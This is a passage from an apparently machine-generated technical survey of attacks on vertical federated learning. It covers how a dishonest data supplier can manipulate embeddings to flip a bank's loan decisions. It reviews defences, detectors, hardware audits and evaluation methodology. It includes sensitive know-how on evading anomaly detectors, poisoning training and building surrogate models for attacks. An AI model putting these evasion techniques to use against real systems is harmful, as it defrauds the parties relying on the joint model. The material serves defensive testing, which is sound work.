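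That variant is not part of CoPur, and it would face the basic difficulty with repair in VFL. The server can restore the company's embedding only as far as the bank's data predict it, but the collaboration is worthwhile because the company supplies information that the bank's data can't predict. No one else can check that information. Repair therefore suits a network of sensors with overlapping data much better than a bank with one data supplier.

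CoPur also assumes that nobody attacks the training. Liu, Xie and colleagues concede that a malicious party in VFL would probably attack both training and prediction. If the company used Qiu and colleagues' poisoning phase, the autoencoder would learn what is normal from "clean" embeddings that include the planted vector. RVFR, a related framework by several of the same researchers, addresses this by recovering the true embeddings during training as well as prediction. It assumes that these embeddings lie in a low-dimensional space and that the attacker altered only a few samples.

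### What CoPur achieved in tests

The experiments used two datasets. In NUS-WIDE, two parties held image features and two held text features. In ExtraSensory, ten parties held different readings from a phone and a smartwatch, which were used to predict whether the user was sitting. One party attacked in each experiment. The attacker held 500 of the 1,634 features in NUS-WIDE and only the time of day in ExtraSensory.

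In the targeted attack, the attacker had true gradients and no limit on the size of its embedding. In the other attack, sign flipping, the attacker multiplies its honest embedding by −10, which requires no queries, labels or knowledge of the model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Random subsets" is a version of Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation that hides whole parties instead of pixels.

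| Defence | NUS-WIDE, targeted | NUS-WIDE, sign flipping | ExtraSensory, targeted | ExtraSensory, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5 | 68.4 | 40.4 | 83.5 |
| Autoencoder projection | 81.3 | 64.3 | 53.6 | 86.2 |
| Randomised smoothing | 41.8 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 83.6 |
| Random subsets | 65.3 | 77.2 | 59.6 | 82.2 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 80.8 | 19.8 | 84.9 |
| CoPur | 83.7 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 85.7 |

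CoPur outperformed the other defences under every attack. On ExtraSensory, when there was no attack, the model was 2.2 percentage points more accurate with CoPur than with no defence. According to *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, this is likely because the autoencoder also removes small measurement errors.

Plain projection was almost as good as CoPur against the targeted attack on NUS-WIDE, but it was unreliable elsewhere. Sign flipping did more damage with projection than with no defence. On ExtraSensory, accuracy with projection under the targeted attack had a standard deviation of 35.7 points, so it must have been very low in some runs. A bank that tested projection against only one attack on one trained model could easily misjudge how well it works.

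CoPur's accuracy remained high when three of the ten ExtraSensory parties flipped signs together, but fell clearly with four, which is still fewer than half. The sensors overlap but are far from identical. On NUS-WIDE, CoPur's accuracy under the targeted attack by a text party fell from 83.7 to 71.8 per cent when one of the image parties sent nothing.

Each prediction took a few seconds on a graphics card. A loan applicant can wait that long, but a card payment probably can't.

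None of these attacks estimated gradients from queries. The targeted attack had better gradients than a real party would get, but it minimised the top model's loss with the repair step left out, so it was not an adaptive attack. An attacker who accounted for the repair would look for embeddings that change the prediction and also fit the other parties' embeddings, and these results don't show how often such embeddings exist.

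### Retraining on attacked samples

Developers can also train the model to predict correctly from manipulated embeddings, instead of correcting the embeddings at prediction time. One way is adversarial training. Qiu and colleagues had ruled it out for VFL, but Pang and colleagues tried it on models they trained themselves.

The table shows what percentage of its inputs the attacker could make dominating at the 95 per cent threshold, using true gradients. The figures before retraining are for the bounded attack. The paper doesn't specify the variant used after retraining, but most of the results are closest to those for the bounded attack. For the credit data, the accuracy columns show the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

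| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NUS-WIDE | 42.8 | 34.9 | 77.35 | 73.13 |
| Credit-card default | 87.6 | 96.0 | 0.745 | 0.735 |
| Vehicle shapes | 87.9 | 89.6 | 84.00 | 84.00 |
| MNIST | 34.5 | 33.4 | 97.78 | 97.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 86.55 | 85.97 |

Only NUS-WIDE shows a noticeable improvement, and there the model lost more than 4 percentage points of accuracy. Retraining did help against ordinary adversarial examples, which aim to change the prediction for one particular sample. The retrained models classified between 64 and 90 per cent of these correctly, compared with less than 30 per cent for the original models. Pang and colleagues conclude that resistance to such examples doesn't carry over to inputs that cancel the other party's influence on nearly every sample.

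The *CoPur* experiments had similar results, with one exception. Against the targeted attack on ExtraSensory, adversarial training left the model with half the accuracy of an undefended one, even though the developers knew which label the attacker wanted. A variant that attacked one party's block at a time during training reduced accuracy to zero. The exception was sign flipping on NUS-WIDE, where adversarial training was nearly as good as CoPur. One likely reason for the failures is that the attacker could make its embedding any size, so no finite set of training attacks could cover every case. Limiting embedding size might make adversarial training more useful, but neither group tested the two together.

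Pang and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned a finished model on dominating inputs they had already found. On MNIST, 64.2 per cent of these inputs stopped dominating the prediction, and accuracy rose by 0.04 per cent. On CIFAR-10, 94.0 per cent of them stopped dominating, and accuracy fell by 0.62 per cent.

These figures are excellent relative to the accuracy lost, but they cover only inputs prepared against the previous version of each model. Pang and colleagues did not test the tuned models on new inputs that an attacker would find by querying them. They think it is hard to rule out new dominating inputs as long as every party makes a real contribution, and they suggest alternating between fuzz testing and fine-tuning until the search finds hardly any more.

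They also warn that fine-tuning neutralises the attacker's inputs by making the other parties' data count for more, so if one of those parties later turns malicious, it will find the model easier to dominate. This may be acceptable in a system with one bank and one supplier, since the bank makes the decision anyway. With several suppliers, fine-tuning against the one the bank suspects would also give the others more influence over the model. The bank should therefore count dominating inputs for every party after each round of fine-tuning, not only for the party whose attack prompted it.

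### Screening out suspicious embeddings

A detector only has to decide whether an embedding is genuine, which seems easier than restoring the right answer. To build their detector, Pang and colleagues collected the embeddings of dominating inputs and an equal number of normal ones, grouped them into five clusters with K-means, and labelled each cluster normal or malicious according to what it mostly contained.

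At the 95 per cent threshold, the detector's accuracy was 60.40 per cent on CIFAR-10, 64.16 on MNIST, 72.41 on the credit data, 74.25 on NUS-WIDE and 85.09 on the vehicle data, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 32.67 per cent. A detector that caught a fifth of the attacks and raised no false alarms would have about the same F1 score and accuracy. Inputs that met the stricter 99 per cent threshold were easier to detect, presumably because they needed larger changes.

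Manipulation is easier to detect in the embeddings than in the features. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish bounded attack inputs from normal ones, and it achieved an ROC score of 0.54, close to guessing. Even if a bank persuaded the company to let it inspect the raw data, this might therefore not help it much in detecting attacks.

Testing a detector on equal numbers of attacks and normal inputs also makes it look more useful than it would be where attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 applications carry a manipulated embedding and that the detector is right 75 per cent of the time on both kinds. It flags 75 of the manipulated applications and 2,475 honest ones, so 97 per cent of its alarms are false. The clustering method also needs correctly labelled examples of attacks to label its clusters, which is why Pang and colleagues consider it hard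 to deploy.

Other detectors can be trained on honest embeddings alone. Tan and colleagues tested two of them in 2025. Kernel density estimation measures how many training embeddings lie close to the new one. The other detector measures how far an autoencoder's reconstruction is from the input and rejects the sample if the gap is too large, rather than passing on the reconstruction. Both had a separate component for each class and a threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. Such a threshold rejects about one honest sample in 20 by design, which is already a considerable cost for a lender.

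Attacks that were not designed to evade a detector often failed. Tan and colleagues tested a version of Qiu and colleagues' attack that uses a substitute model instead of queries, and the autoencoder detector reduced its ASR to zero in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Density estimation was less reliable, reducing the ASR to zero in three combinations but allowing it to reach 69.18 per cent on CIFAR-100.

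Tan and colleagues' own attack, VTarbel, keeps its embeddings within the range that a detector would accept. Its attack success rate was 88 to 96 per cent in six of the eight combinations, whichever detector the server used. The exceptions were CIFAR-100, with 41 to 53 per cent, and a tabular version of MNIST, with about 39 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked about as well when the attacker guessed the wrong kind of detector.

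A stricter threshold, at the 30th percentile, lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 29.25 per cent, but the detector then rejects about 70 per cent of honest samples, which no lender would accept. When the attacker also became more cautious, its ASR rose again to 62.03 per cent. An attacker that aims for the densest region of normal embeddings can produce embeddings that look more normal than those of many honest customers.

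When Tan and colleagues reduced the attacker's share of the features from 90 to 10 per cent on two tabular datasets, the attack success rate declined gradually. With fewer features, the attacker's copies of the model and the detector were less accurate, and the honest party's data counteracted more of the manipulation. At a 60 per cent share, the attack success rate was 91.97 per cent on tabular MNIST and 90.73 per cent on tabular Fashion-MNIST. Raising the number of parties from two to ten, each with an equal share, had a similar effect to shrinking the attacker's share.

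The MNIST figure is surprising next to the 39 per cent from the main experiment, where the attacker held half of the features. The main experiment split each digit's list of pixels in two, while the test of feature shares distributed the pixels at random. Scattered pixels give the attacker a rough view of the whole digit, which probably explains much of the gap.

VTarbel doesn't estimate gradients from queries, but an attacker that does could add the same kind of penalty for unusual embeddings to its own search. VTarbel's success therefore suggests that screening may be unreliable against query-based attackers too.

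Huang and colleagues reported a result even worse for defenders with their offline attack, which lowered accuracy by an average of 34.49 percentage points across four datasets. They tested three detectors, VFedAD, P-GAN and VFLIP, on an equal mix of tampered and honest samples. On average, the detectors caught 29.28 per cent of the tampered samples, and only 52.53 per cent of their alarms were correct. These figures imply that they also flagged about 26 per cent of the honest samples. The detectors come from work on poisoned training, where the attacker must disturb many samples over a long time and leaves clearer statistical traces. Huang and colleagues' attacker behaves honestly during training and keeps its false embeddings close to the true ones.

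### Auditing the supplier's computation

An embedding can look normal and still be false, so Huang and colleagues propose to check how the supplier produced it. Their method, VeFIA, relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. The supplier installs one, and the bank can verify from a distance that the right program is running inside it. In the loan example, an audit would work like this:

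1. Before the system goes into use, the parties record a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the company's tested bottom model and of its stored data.
2. The company computes its embeddings as usual, on its own fast hardware, and sends them off.
3. For a secret random sample of customers, the protected area loads the company's data and model and checks both against the recorded hashes.
4. It runs the first layers of the bottom model, which reveal the most about the data, and sends the intermediate result to a coordinator, an outside firm with more computing power, which runs the remaining layers.
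5. The bank compares this trusted result with the embedding it received. If they differ, it can stop the collaboration and reclaim its fees.

The method avoids the conflict between privacy and auditing because the company never shows its records to the bank. The coordinator might still be able to reconstruct some of the data from the intermediate result, so the parties train a disturbance that removes as much private information from that result as possible. According to Huang and colleagues, this reduces the risk of leakage by 72.9 per cent on average and lowers accuracy by 0.51 per cent.

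The audit runs alongside normal predictions, so it adds no waiting time, and its overhead is 0.56 per cent. In the experiments, it made no mistakes on the samples it checked. If the supplier tampers with more than 5.4 per cent of predictions, the bank detects this with 99.99 per cent probability.

The last figure depends on how many samples the bank audits. If a fraction $K$ of all predictions is false and the bank checks $n$ at random, it finds at least one false embedding with probability

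$$1 - (1-K)^n$$

When $K = 0.054$, it takes about 166 audits to reach a probability of 99.99 per cent. The table shows what the same number of audits would achieve against a supplier that cheats less often.

| Share of false embeddings | Chance of detection with 166 audits |
| --- | --- |
| 5.4% | 99.99% |
| 2% | 97% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 15% |

A company that sells one approval in a thousand would therefore usually escape. But a query-based attacker has to send many altered embeddings before it can sell anything, and this is the only defence in this section that uses those queries as evidence against the attacker. On Qiu and colleagues' bankruptcy data, the attack needed about 200 queries. If the company hid them among 10,000 applications, the queries would make up 2 per cent of the total, and the bank would have a 97 per cent chance of catching the company before it sold any approvals.

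Huang and colleagues audit only a sample of requests because their method is meant for fraud checks on card payments, where thousands of requests may arrive at once and the protected hardware can be six or seven times slower than normal. A lender with a few hundred applications a day could probably audit every one, which would also catch the rare false embedding.

The method requires the company to buy suitable hardware, let the bank's program run on it and hand part of its model to the coordinator. The coordinator must not conspire with either side. Huang and colleagues do not consider side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from protected hardware by observing things like timing.

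A matching hash proves that the company used the data it had stored, but not that the data were true. An attacker that writes its embedding directly, as Qiu and colleagues' attacker does, would fail the audit, but one that enters invented shareholdings into its database before anyone records the hash would pass. The second attacker has to find feature values that produce a harmful embedding, which is harder than choosing an embedding freely, but Pang and colleagues' bounded attack shows that it can be done.

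## Testing a defence and measuring its cost in accuracy

A bank can't choose a defence from published figures alone. Zhao and colleagues found that the measured strength of attacks and defences depends heavily on the dataset and the experimental set-up, so a defence that works on somebody else's photographs may fail on the bank's loan data. The bank can run its own test in five steps:

1. Write down the threat model: what the attacker sees, how many queries it may send, how large its embedding may be, whether it can poison the training and whether it knows about the defence.
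2. Measure the undefended model with and without the attack, and train another model without the suspect party.
3. Retrain with the defence at several strengths, and repeat this at several feature ratios.
4. Report main-task accuracy and accuracy under attack side by side for every combination.
5. Attack the most promising versions again with adaptive attacks, including some that send no queries.

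Qiu and colleagues point out that a defence can stop one part of their attack, such as the search for an embedding, and still leave the model open to poisoning. The bank should therefore test each defence on both a model that every party trained honestly and a poisoned model.

Qiu and colleagues balanced the classes in their tabular datasets by oversampling, which usually means copying records from the rarer class, before splitting the data into training and test sets. Copies of the same bankrupt company's record could then appear in both sets, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. A bank can avoid this by splitting the data first and balancing only the training set.

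### Why the attack success rate misleads

A low ASR, such as 10 per cent on a ten-class task, can mean that the defence has reduced the model to guessing, as Qiu and colleagues suspected in their dropout test.

Papers also use different denominators for the ASR. Qiu and colleagues' formula divides the number of samples assigned to the target class by the total number of test samples. If the ten classes were equally common, a perfect model would have an ASR of 10 per cent without any attack, because a tenth of the samples belong to the target class. Their result of 0.01 per cent for getting horses classified as cars suggests that they counted only samples from the source class. A tester should leave out samples that already belong to the target class, and state how many of the remaining samples the model assigns to that class when every party is honest.

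Two other measures are more informative:

- **Accuracy under attack** is the share of attacked samples that the model still classifies correctly.
- **Conditional success** is the attacker's success rate on samples that the model classified correctly before the attack and that don't belong to the target class.

Suppose 100 applicants deserve rejection and the model wrongly approves 20 of them without an attack. Under attack it approves 60, including the same 20. The attack success rate (ASR) is 60 per cent and the accuracy under attack is 40 per cent. The attacker changes 40 of the 80 correct decisions, so the conditional success rate is 50 per cent.

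Huang and colleagues' results on the bank-marketing data show how much ordinary mistakes can matter. The model got 25.03 per cent of samples wrong without an attack and 45.78 per cent wrong under attack. This fall in accuracy means the attacker spoiled at least 27.7 per cent of the predictions that had been correct.

Conditional success can still make a bad defence look good. If a defended model classifies only the easiest samples correctly, the attacker's success rate is measured only on those samples, which are probably the hardest to flip. Comparing the defended and undefended models on samples that both classified correctly is fairer. A lender that rejects everyone would score perfectly on all three measures in the example above, because none of the 100 applicants deserved a loan. The test therefore also needs creditworthy applicants, and it should report error rates separately for each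 class. Overall accuracy isn't enough when one class is much more common. If 90 of every 100 applicants deserved a loan, a model that approved everyone would be 90 per cent accurate.

### Sweeping the defence's strength

Most defences have an adjustable strength, such as the amount of noise or the number of neurons removed, and a test at one strength can miss the useful range. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) tested each privacy defence at several strengths, for instance keeping 10, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the gradient values, and scored privacy leakage and lost accuracy together.

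He and Chang did the same for several defences against their hijacking attack. One was pruning, which removes the neurons in the top model that appear most sensitive to manipulation. Another added random noise to the attacker's embedding 100 times and took a majority vote. The third, VFLIP, uses an autoencoder to find and repair suspicious embeddings. The table gives the results with two parties. Noise levels are multiples of the standard deviation of the training embeddings.

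| Defence | CIFAR-10: ASR (%) | CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | ImageNette: ASR (%) | ImageNette: accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.2–99.8 | 83.2–83.4 | 99.3–100 | 78.6–79.2 |
| Pruning, 10 neurons | 93.8 | 82.8 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
| Pruning, 30 neurons | 89.1 | 62.5 | 4.7 | 63.9 |
| Pruning, 50 neurons | 4.3 | 44.2 | 0 | 46.2 |
| Noise of 0.5 | 92.5 | 78.1 | 99.4 | 72.4 |
| Noise of 1 | 69.6 | 65.3 | 83.2 | 60.6 |
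| VFLIP | 38.4 | 76.5 | 92.5 | 78.6 |

Removing 30 neurons nearly stopped the attack on ImageNette. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the attack still succeeded 89 per cent of the time. VFLIP had a clear effect on CIFAR-10 but very little on ImageNette.

The ASR of zero after removing 50 neurons is suspicious. He and Chang define ASR as the share of test samples that the model assigns to the target class during an attack. If those samples included genuine members of that class, the pruned model classified none of them correctly. Accuracy for each class would show whether pruning had stopped the model from predicting the target class at all.

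The sweep must include the feature ratio because a defence can work at one ratio and fail at another, as normalisation did. Testing four strengths, five feature ratios and three random starting points requires 60 models. A bank with one supplier could save time by testing only the supplier's current share of the features and the largest share it might later hold.

Chance also affects the results. If two models are 92 and 89 per cent accurate on separate sets of 1,000 samples, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Testing both on the same samples usually gives a more precise comparison. The bank should choose the defence's strength on one set of data and report the final result on another, because the best of 60 results is partly due to luck.

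Some researchers combine protection and accuracy into one number. *FedPass* (2023), which concerns privacy attacks, uses Calibrated Averaged Performance. This multiplies main-task accuracy by the attacker's error in recovering private data, then averages the product over the tested strengths:

$$\text{CAP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \text{accuracy}_k \times \text{recovery error}_k$$

A version for hijacking could replace the recovery error with one minus the ASR. At a single strength, a model with 46 per cent accuracy and an ASR of zero would then score 0.46. A model with 92 per cent accuracy and an ASR of 50 per cent would get the same score, although few banks would consider the two equally useful.

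A clearer approach is to set a limit on the loss of accuracy beforehand and look for the strongest protection within it. *PRIVEE* states its privacy problem this way, with a loss of 1 percentage point as an example. Its results also show why a tester should report accuracy with and without the defence, not only the difference. Its main comparison lists one noise-based defence as changing accuracy by −63.7 points on MNIST and +60.3 on CIFAR-100, although the text describes that defence as reducing accuracy substantially. If the table also gave both accuracies, a reader could see whether the plus sign was a mistake.

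### A model without the suspect party

Comparing the defended model with the undefended joint model measures how much the defence reduces accuracy. To judge whether the collaboration is still worthwhile, the bank also needs a baseline model trained without the suspect party. This is the bank's own model if there are only two parties, or a joint model of all the others if there are several suppliers. If main-task accuracy under the defence falls below this baseline, the bank no longer has a reason to cooperate with that supplier.

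Sun and colleagues studied a different attack, in which the passive party tries to predict the labels by itself. Across their tests, rival defences achieved low attack accuracy only when the joint model was hardly better than independent training. On CIFAR-10, holding the attacker to random guessing with these defences reduced model accuracy by more than 12 per cent. Sun and colleagues' own method, which removes information about the labels from the passive party's embeddings, reduced it by less than 2 per cent.

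The bank needs to train its own model as the baseline. Simply replacing the company's embedding with zeros in the finished joint model will underestimate how well the bank could do alone, as Sun and colleagues' experiment with a departed party showed. The bank can also train its own model on all its customers, whereas the joint model can use only the customers the bank shares with the company.

The baseline is also useful if the bank suspects the company of an attack. Zhao and colleagues note that excluding a suspected participant usually means rebuilding the whole system, but a bank that has already trained a model without the company can switch to that model the same day.

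### When the defence pays

Suppose, as an illustration, that a defence lowers main-task accuracy from 92 to 89 per cent and raises accuracy under attack from 15 to 55 per cent. Let $a$ be the share of requests under attack. The overall accuracy is

$$0.92(1-a) + 0.15a = 0.92 - 0.77a$$

without the defence and

$$0.89(1-a) + 0.55a = 0.89 - 0.34a$$

with it. The two are equal when $0.43a = 0.03$, so the defence pays once more than 3/43, or about 7 per cent, of requests are under attack. In general, if the defence costs $c$ in ordinary accuracy and gains $g$ under attack, it pays when

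$$a > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The bank can also use its own model without the company. The company can't alter that model's predictions, so its accuracy doesn't depend on $a$. The table shows which option gives the most correct decisions.

| Accuracy of the bank alone | Undefended joint model best | Defended joint model best | Bank alone best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | Below 7.0% under attack | 7.0–11.8% | Above 11.8% |
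| 88% | Below 5.2% | Never | Above 5.2% |
| 90% | Below 2.6% | Never | Above 2.6% |

A bank whose own model is 88 per cent accurate should never choose this defence, even though the defended model is 89 per cent accurate on ordinary requests. The undefended model does better when attacks are rare, and the bank's own model does better when they are common. With these figures, the defence is the best choice at some attack rate only if the bank's own model is less than 86.6 per cent accurate. The defended model must therefore be more accurate than the bank's own model on ordinary requests, but that alone does not justify the defence.

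This calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. If a mistake under attack costs $w$ times as much as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

$$a > \frac{c}{c+wg}$$

Suppose that each successful attack produces a bad loan that costs the bank 10,000, while each extra ordinary mistake turns away a customer who would have earned it 500. Then $w = 20$, and the defence is worth using if more than 0.37 per cent of requests are under attack, or about one in 270. In a medical system, by contrast, the defence might cause missed tumours while attacks caused only unnecessary second examinations. If a missed tumour were 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary examination, the defence would be worth using only if more than 60 per cent of requests were under attack.

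A bank rarely knows $a$, but it can make a rough estimate. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the company is dishonest, and that a dishonest company would attack a fifth of requests, the expected share of attacked requests is 1 per cent. That is too low to justify the defence when all mistakes cost the same, but more than high enough in the loan example with unequal costs. A bank that could not survive a large attack might reasonably use the defence even when it is not worthwhile on average.

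The gain under attack is often the least certain figure. If a better attack lowered the defended model's accuracy from 55 to 20 per cent, the gain would shrink from 40 points to 5, and the break-even share would rise from 7 to 37.5 per cent.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the gradients, so an ordinary attack can fail even though harmful embeddings still exist. If the server rounds the company's embedding, for example, small test changes may not affect the answer, but an embedding that turns "reject" into "approve" may still work after rounding. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes such defences as exploiting weaknesses in some attacks rather than eliminating adversarial examples.

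*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identified three forms of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step that has no usable slope, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence is random, as with dropout at prediction time. In the third form, the gradients become so small or so large that the attacker can't use them. It remains unsettled whether the protection from normalisation has anything to do with gradients.

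Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adaptive attacks have also broken or weakened later defences, including the reversed scores, which lost most of their effect once an attacker searched in both directions.

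A simple check for masking is to compare white-box and black-box attacks. An attacker with true gradients should do at least as well as one who must estimate them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) therefore treats it as a strong sign of masking when black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail. If the model resists white-box attacks well and black-box attacks moderately, the defence probably combines masking with some real improvement. A VFL server that can read the embeddings can run both tests because it holds the top model. The comparison isn't conclusive, because estimated gradients also did better than true ones on one undefended model in Pang and colleagues' tests.

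Testers commonly look for four other warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks that take many steps.
- An attack with no limit on its changes doesn't reach 100 per cent success.
- Random search finds harmful inputs that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the attack's success.

In VFL, the second sign needs a small adjustment because even an unlimited attacker controls only part of the input. The tester can let the attack change both parties' embeddings, and the attack should then succeed almost every time. If it doesn't, either the attack has a fault or the model hardly ever predicts the target class.

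Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into a network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they presented a defence that passed the usual five checks even though its apparent robustness came mainly from masking. This matters for VFL because several of its candidate defences also depend on noise.

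A defence should also be tested with an attack built specifically for it. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, warns that an evaluation can give false confidence if the tester assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. It summarises advice from Carlini and colleagues to distrust good results and to include the defence in the attack. If the defence adds noise, the attack should average answers and take larger steps. If the defence repairs embeddings, the attack should search for one that still works after the repair. The tester should keep increasing the number of queries and starting points until the attack stops improving, and report how much effort that took.

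### Surrogate models

An attacker with its own substitute for the top model, called a surrogate or proxy, doesn't need to query the joint model, so a test that uses only query-based attacks would make a strict query limit look like complete protection.

Qiu and colleagues' surrogate is easy for a server to reproduce. It takes the company's embedding as input, so the server can train it on embeddings it has already received, without seeing the company's records. The test has four steps:

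1. Poison the joint model during training by adding the planted vector to some embeddings from the target class.
2. Train the surrogate to predict the class from the attacker's embedding alone, using labels for 1 per cent of the training samples. On CIFAR-10 this was 500 pictures, 50 from each class.
3. Enlarge this small training set by blending pairs of samples and blending their labels in the same proportions.
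4. Start from an embedding that the surrogate confidently puts in the target class, add the planted vector, and follow the surrogate's gradients until its loss falls below a chosen limit.

The attacker can't tell how strongly the bank's data will count against the target class, so it makes the embedding's signal for that class as strong as possible. The attack still worked well at large feature ratios, but not as well as the version with posteriors. Qiu and colleagues think the embedding may fit the surrogate too closely and that the surrogate lacks information about the other party.

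A tester should also build the defence into the surrogate. In image-classification experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks did more damage, on average, when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. Two attacks did not follow this pattern on ImageNet, but they were the weakest in the study. A bank that normalises embeddings but tests only with an undefended surrogate may therefore overestimate its protection.

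Keeping the structure of the top model secret probably adds little protection. Huang and colleagues' offline attack worked best when the surrogate had as many layers as the real top model, but it also worked with other numbers of layers. The attack lowered accuracy from 97.26 to 61.70 per cent on a set of medical images and from 66.99 to 34.67 per cent on CIFAR-10.

### An attack without labels from the training data

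Liu and Jiang's 2025 paper, *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, describes PGAC, an attack that needs neither queries nor labels for the training samples. The attacker instead uses labelled pictures from another source, such as product photographs when the joint model works with webcam pictures. These pictures must include the target class, but they can also include many classes that the joint model doesn't use.

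The attacker trains a proxy that works on both kinds of picture, giving less weight to classes that seem absent from the joint task. It also uses the gradients it received during normal training to make the proxy behave more like the real top model. It then makes up inputs for the other party by emphasising the most informative parts of the outside pictures, and searches for a small change to its own input that succeeds against all of them.

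Liu and Jiang compared PGAC with a version that had real training data, and with Qiu and colleagues' attack when it had to use the same outside pictures. Each of the two parties held half of every picture. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Dataset | PGAC | Attack with real data | Qiu and colleagues' attack with outside pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office-31 | 95.60 | 99.85 | 65.60 |
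| ImageNet-Caltech | 93.83 | 97.73 | 68.05 |
| DomainNet | 89.44 | 92.85 | 61.89 |

On Office-31, the proxy matched the real model's prediction for 91.84 per cent of samples. Using the proxy without the invented inputs lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 95.60 to 83.77 per cent, so a tester who leaves them out would underestimate the attack. Twenty labelled pictures per class were enough for an ASR of 85.31 per cent.

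PGAC also succeeded when the attacker held very few of the features. In one test, the active party kept half of them, and the attacker and 32 honest parties divided the rest. The attacker had about 1.5 per cent of the features, but the ASR was still 85.18 per cent. This is surprising, since other attacks weakened considerably when the attacker's share shrank, and the test is worth repeating on other data. All the experiments used images, so they don't show whether a lender's supplier could do the same with tabular data. However, a financial company that also makes loans might have its own labelled records of similar customers.

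Liu and Jiang tested three defences on Office-31, all of which alter the gradients that parties receive during training. The first adds noise, which had little effect in small amounts but could stop the attack in large enough amounts. The second sends only the largest gradient values, and it hardly helped, probably because those values carry the information about the labels. The third, private training, adds noise to individual gradient values and keeps only those above a threshold. It stopped PGAC when it kept a quarter of the values or fewer, but main-task accuracy then fell to 61.38 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent for undefended models in the tests with more parties. Liu and Jiang don't report how accurate the active party would be alone, so it is unclear whether collaborating would still be worthwhile with this defence.
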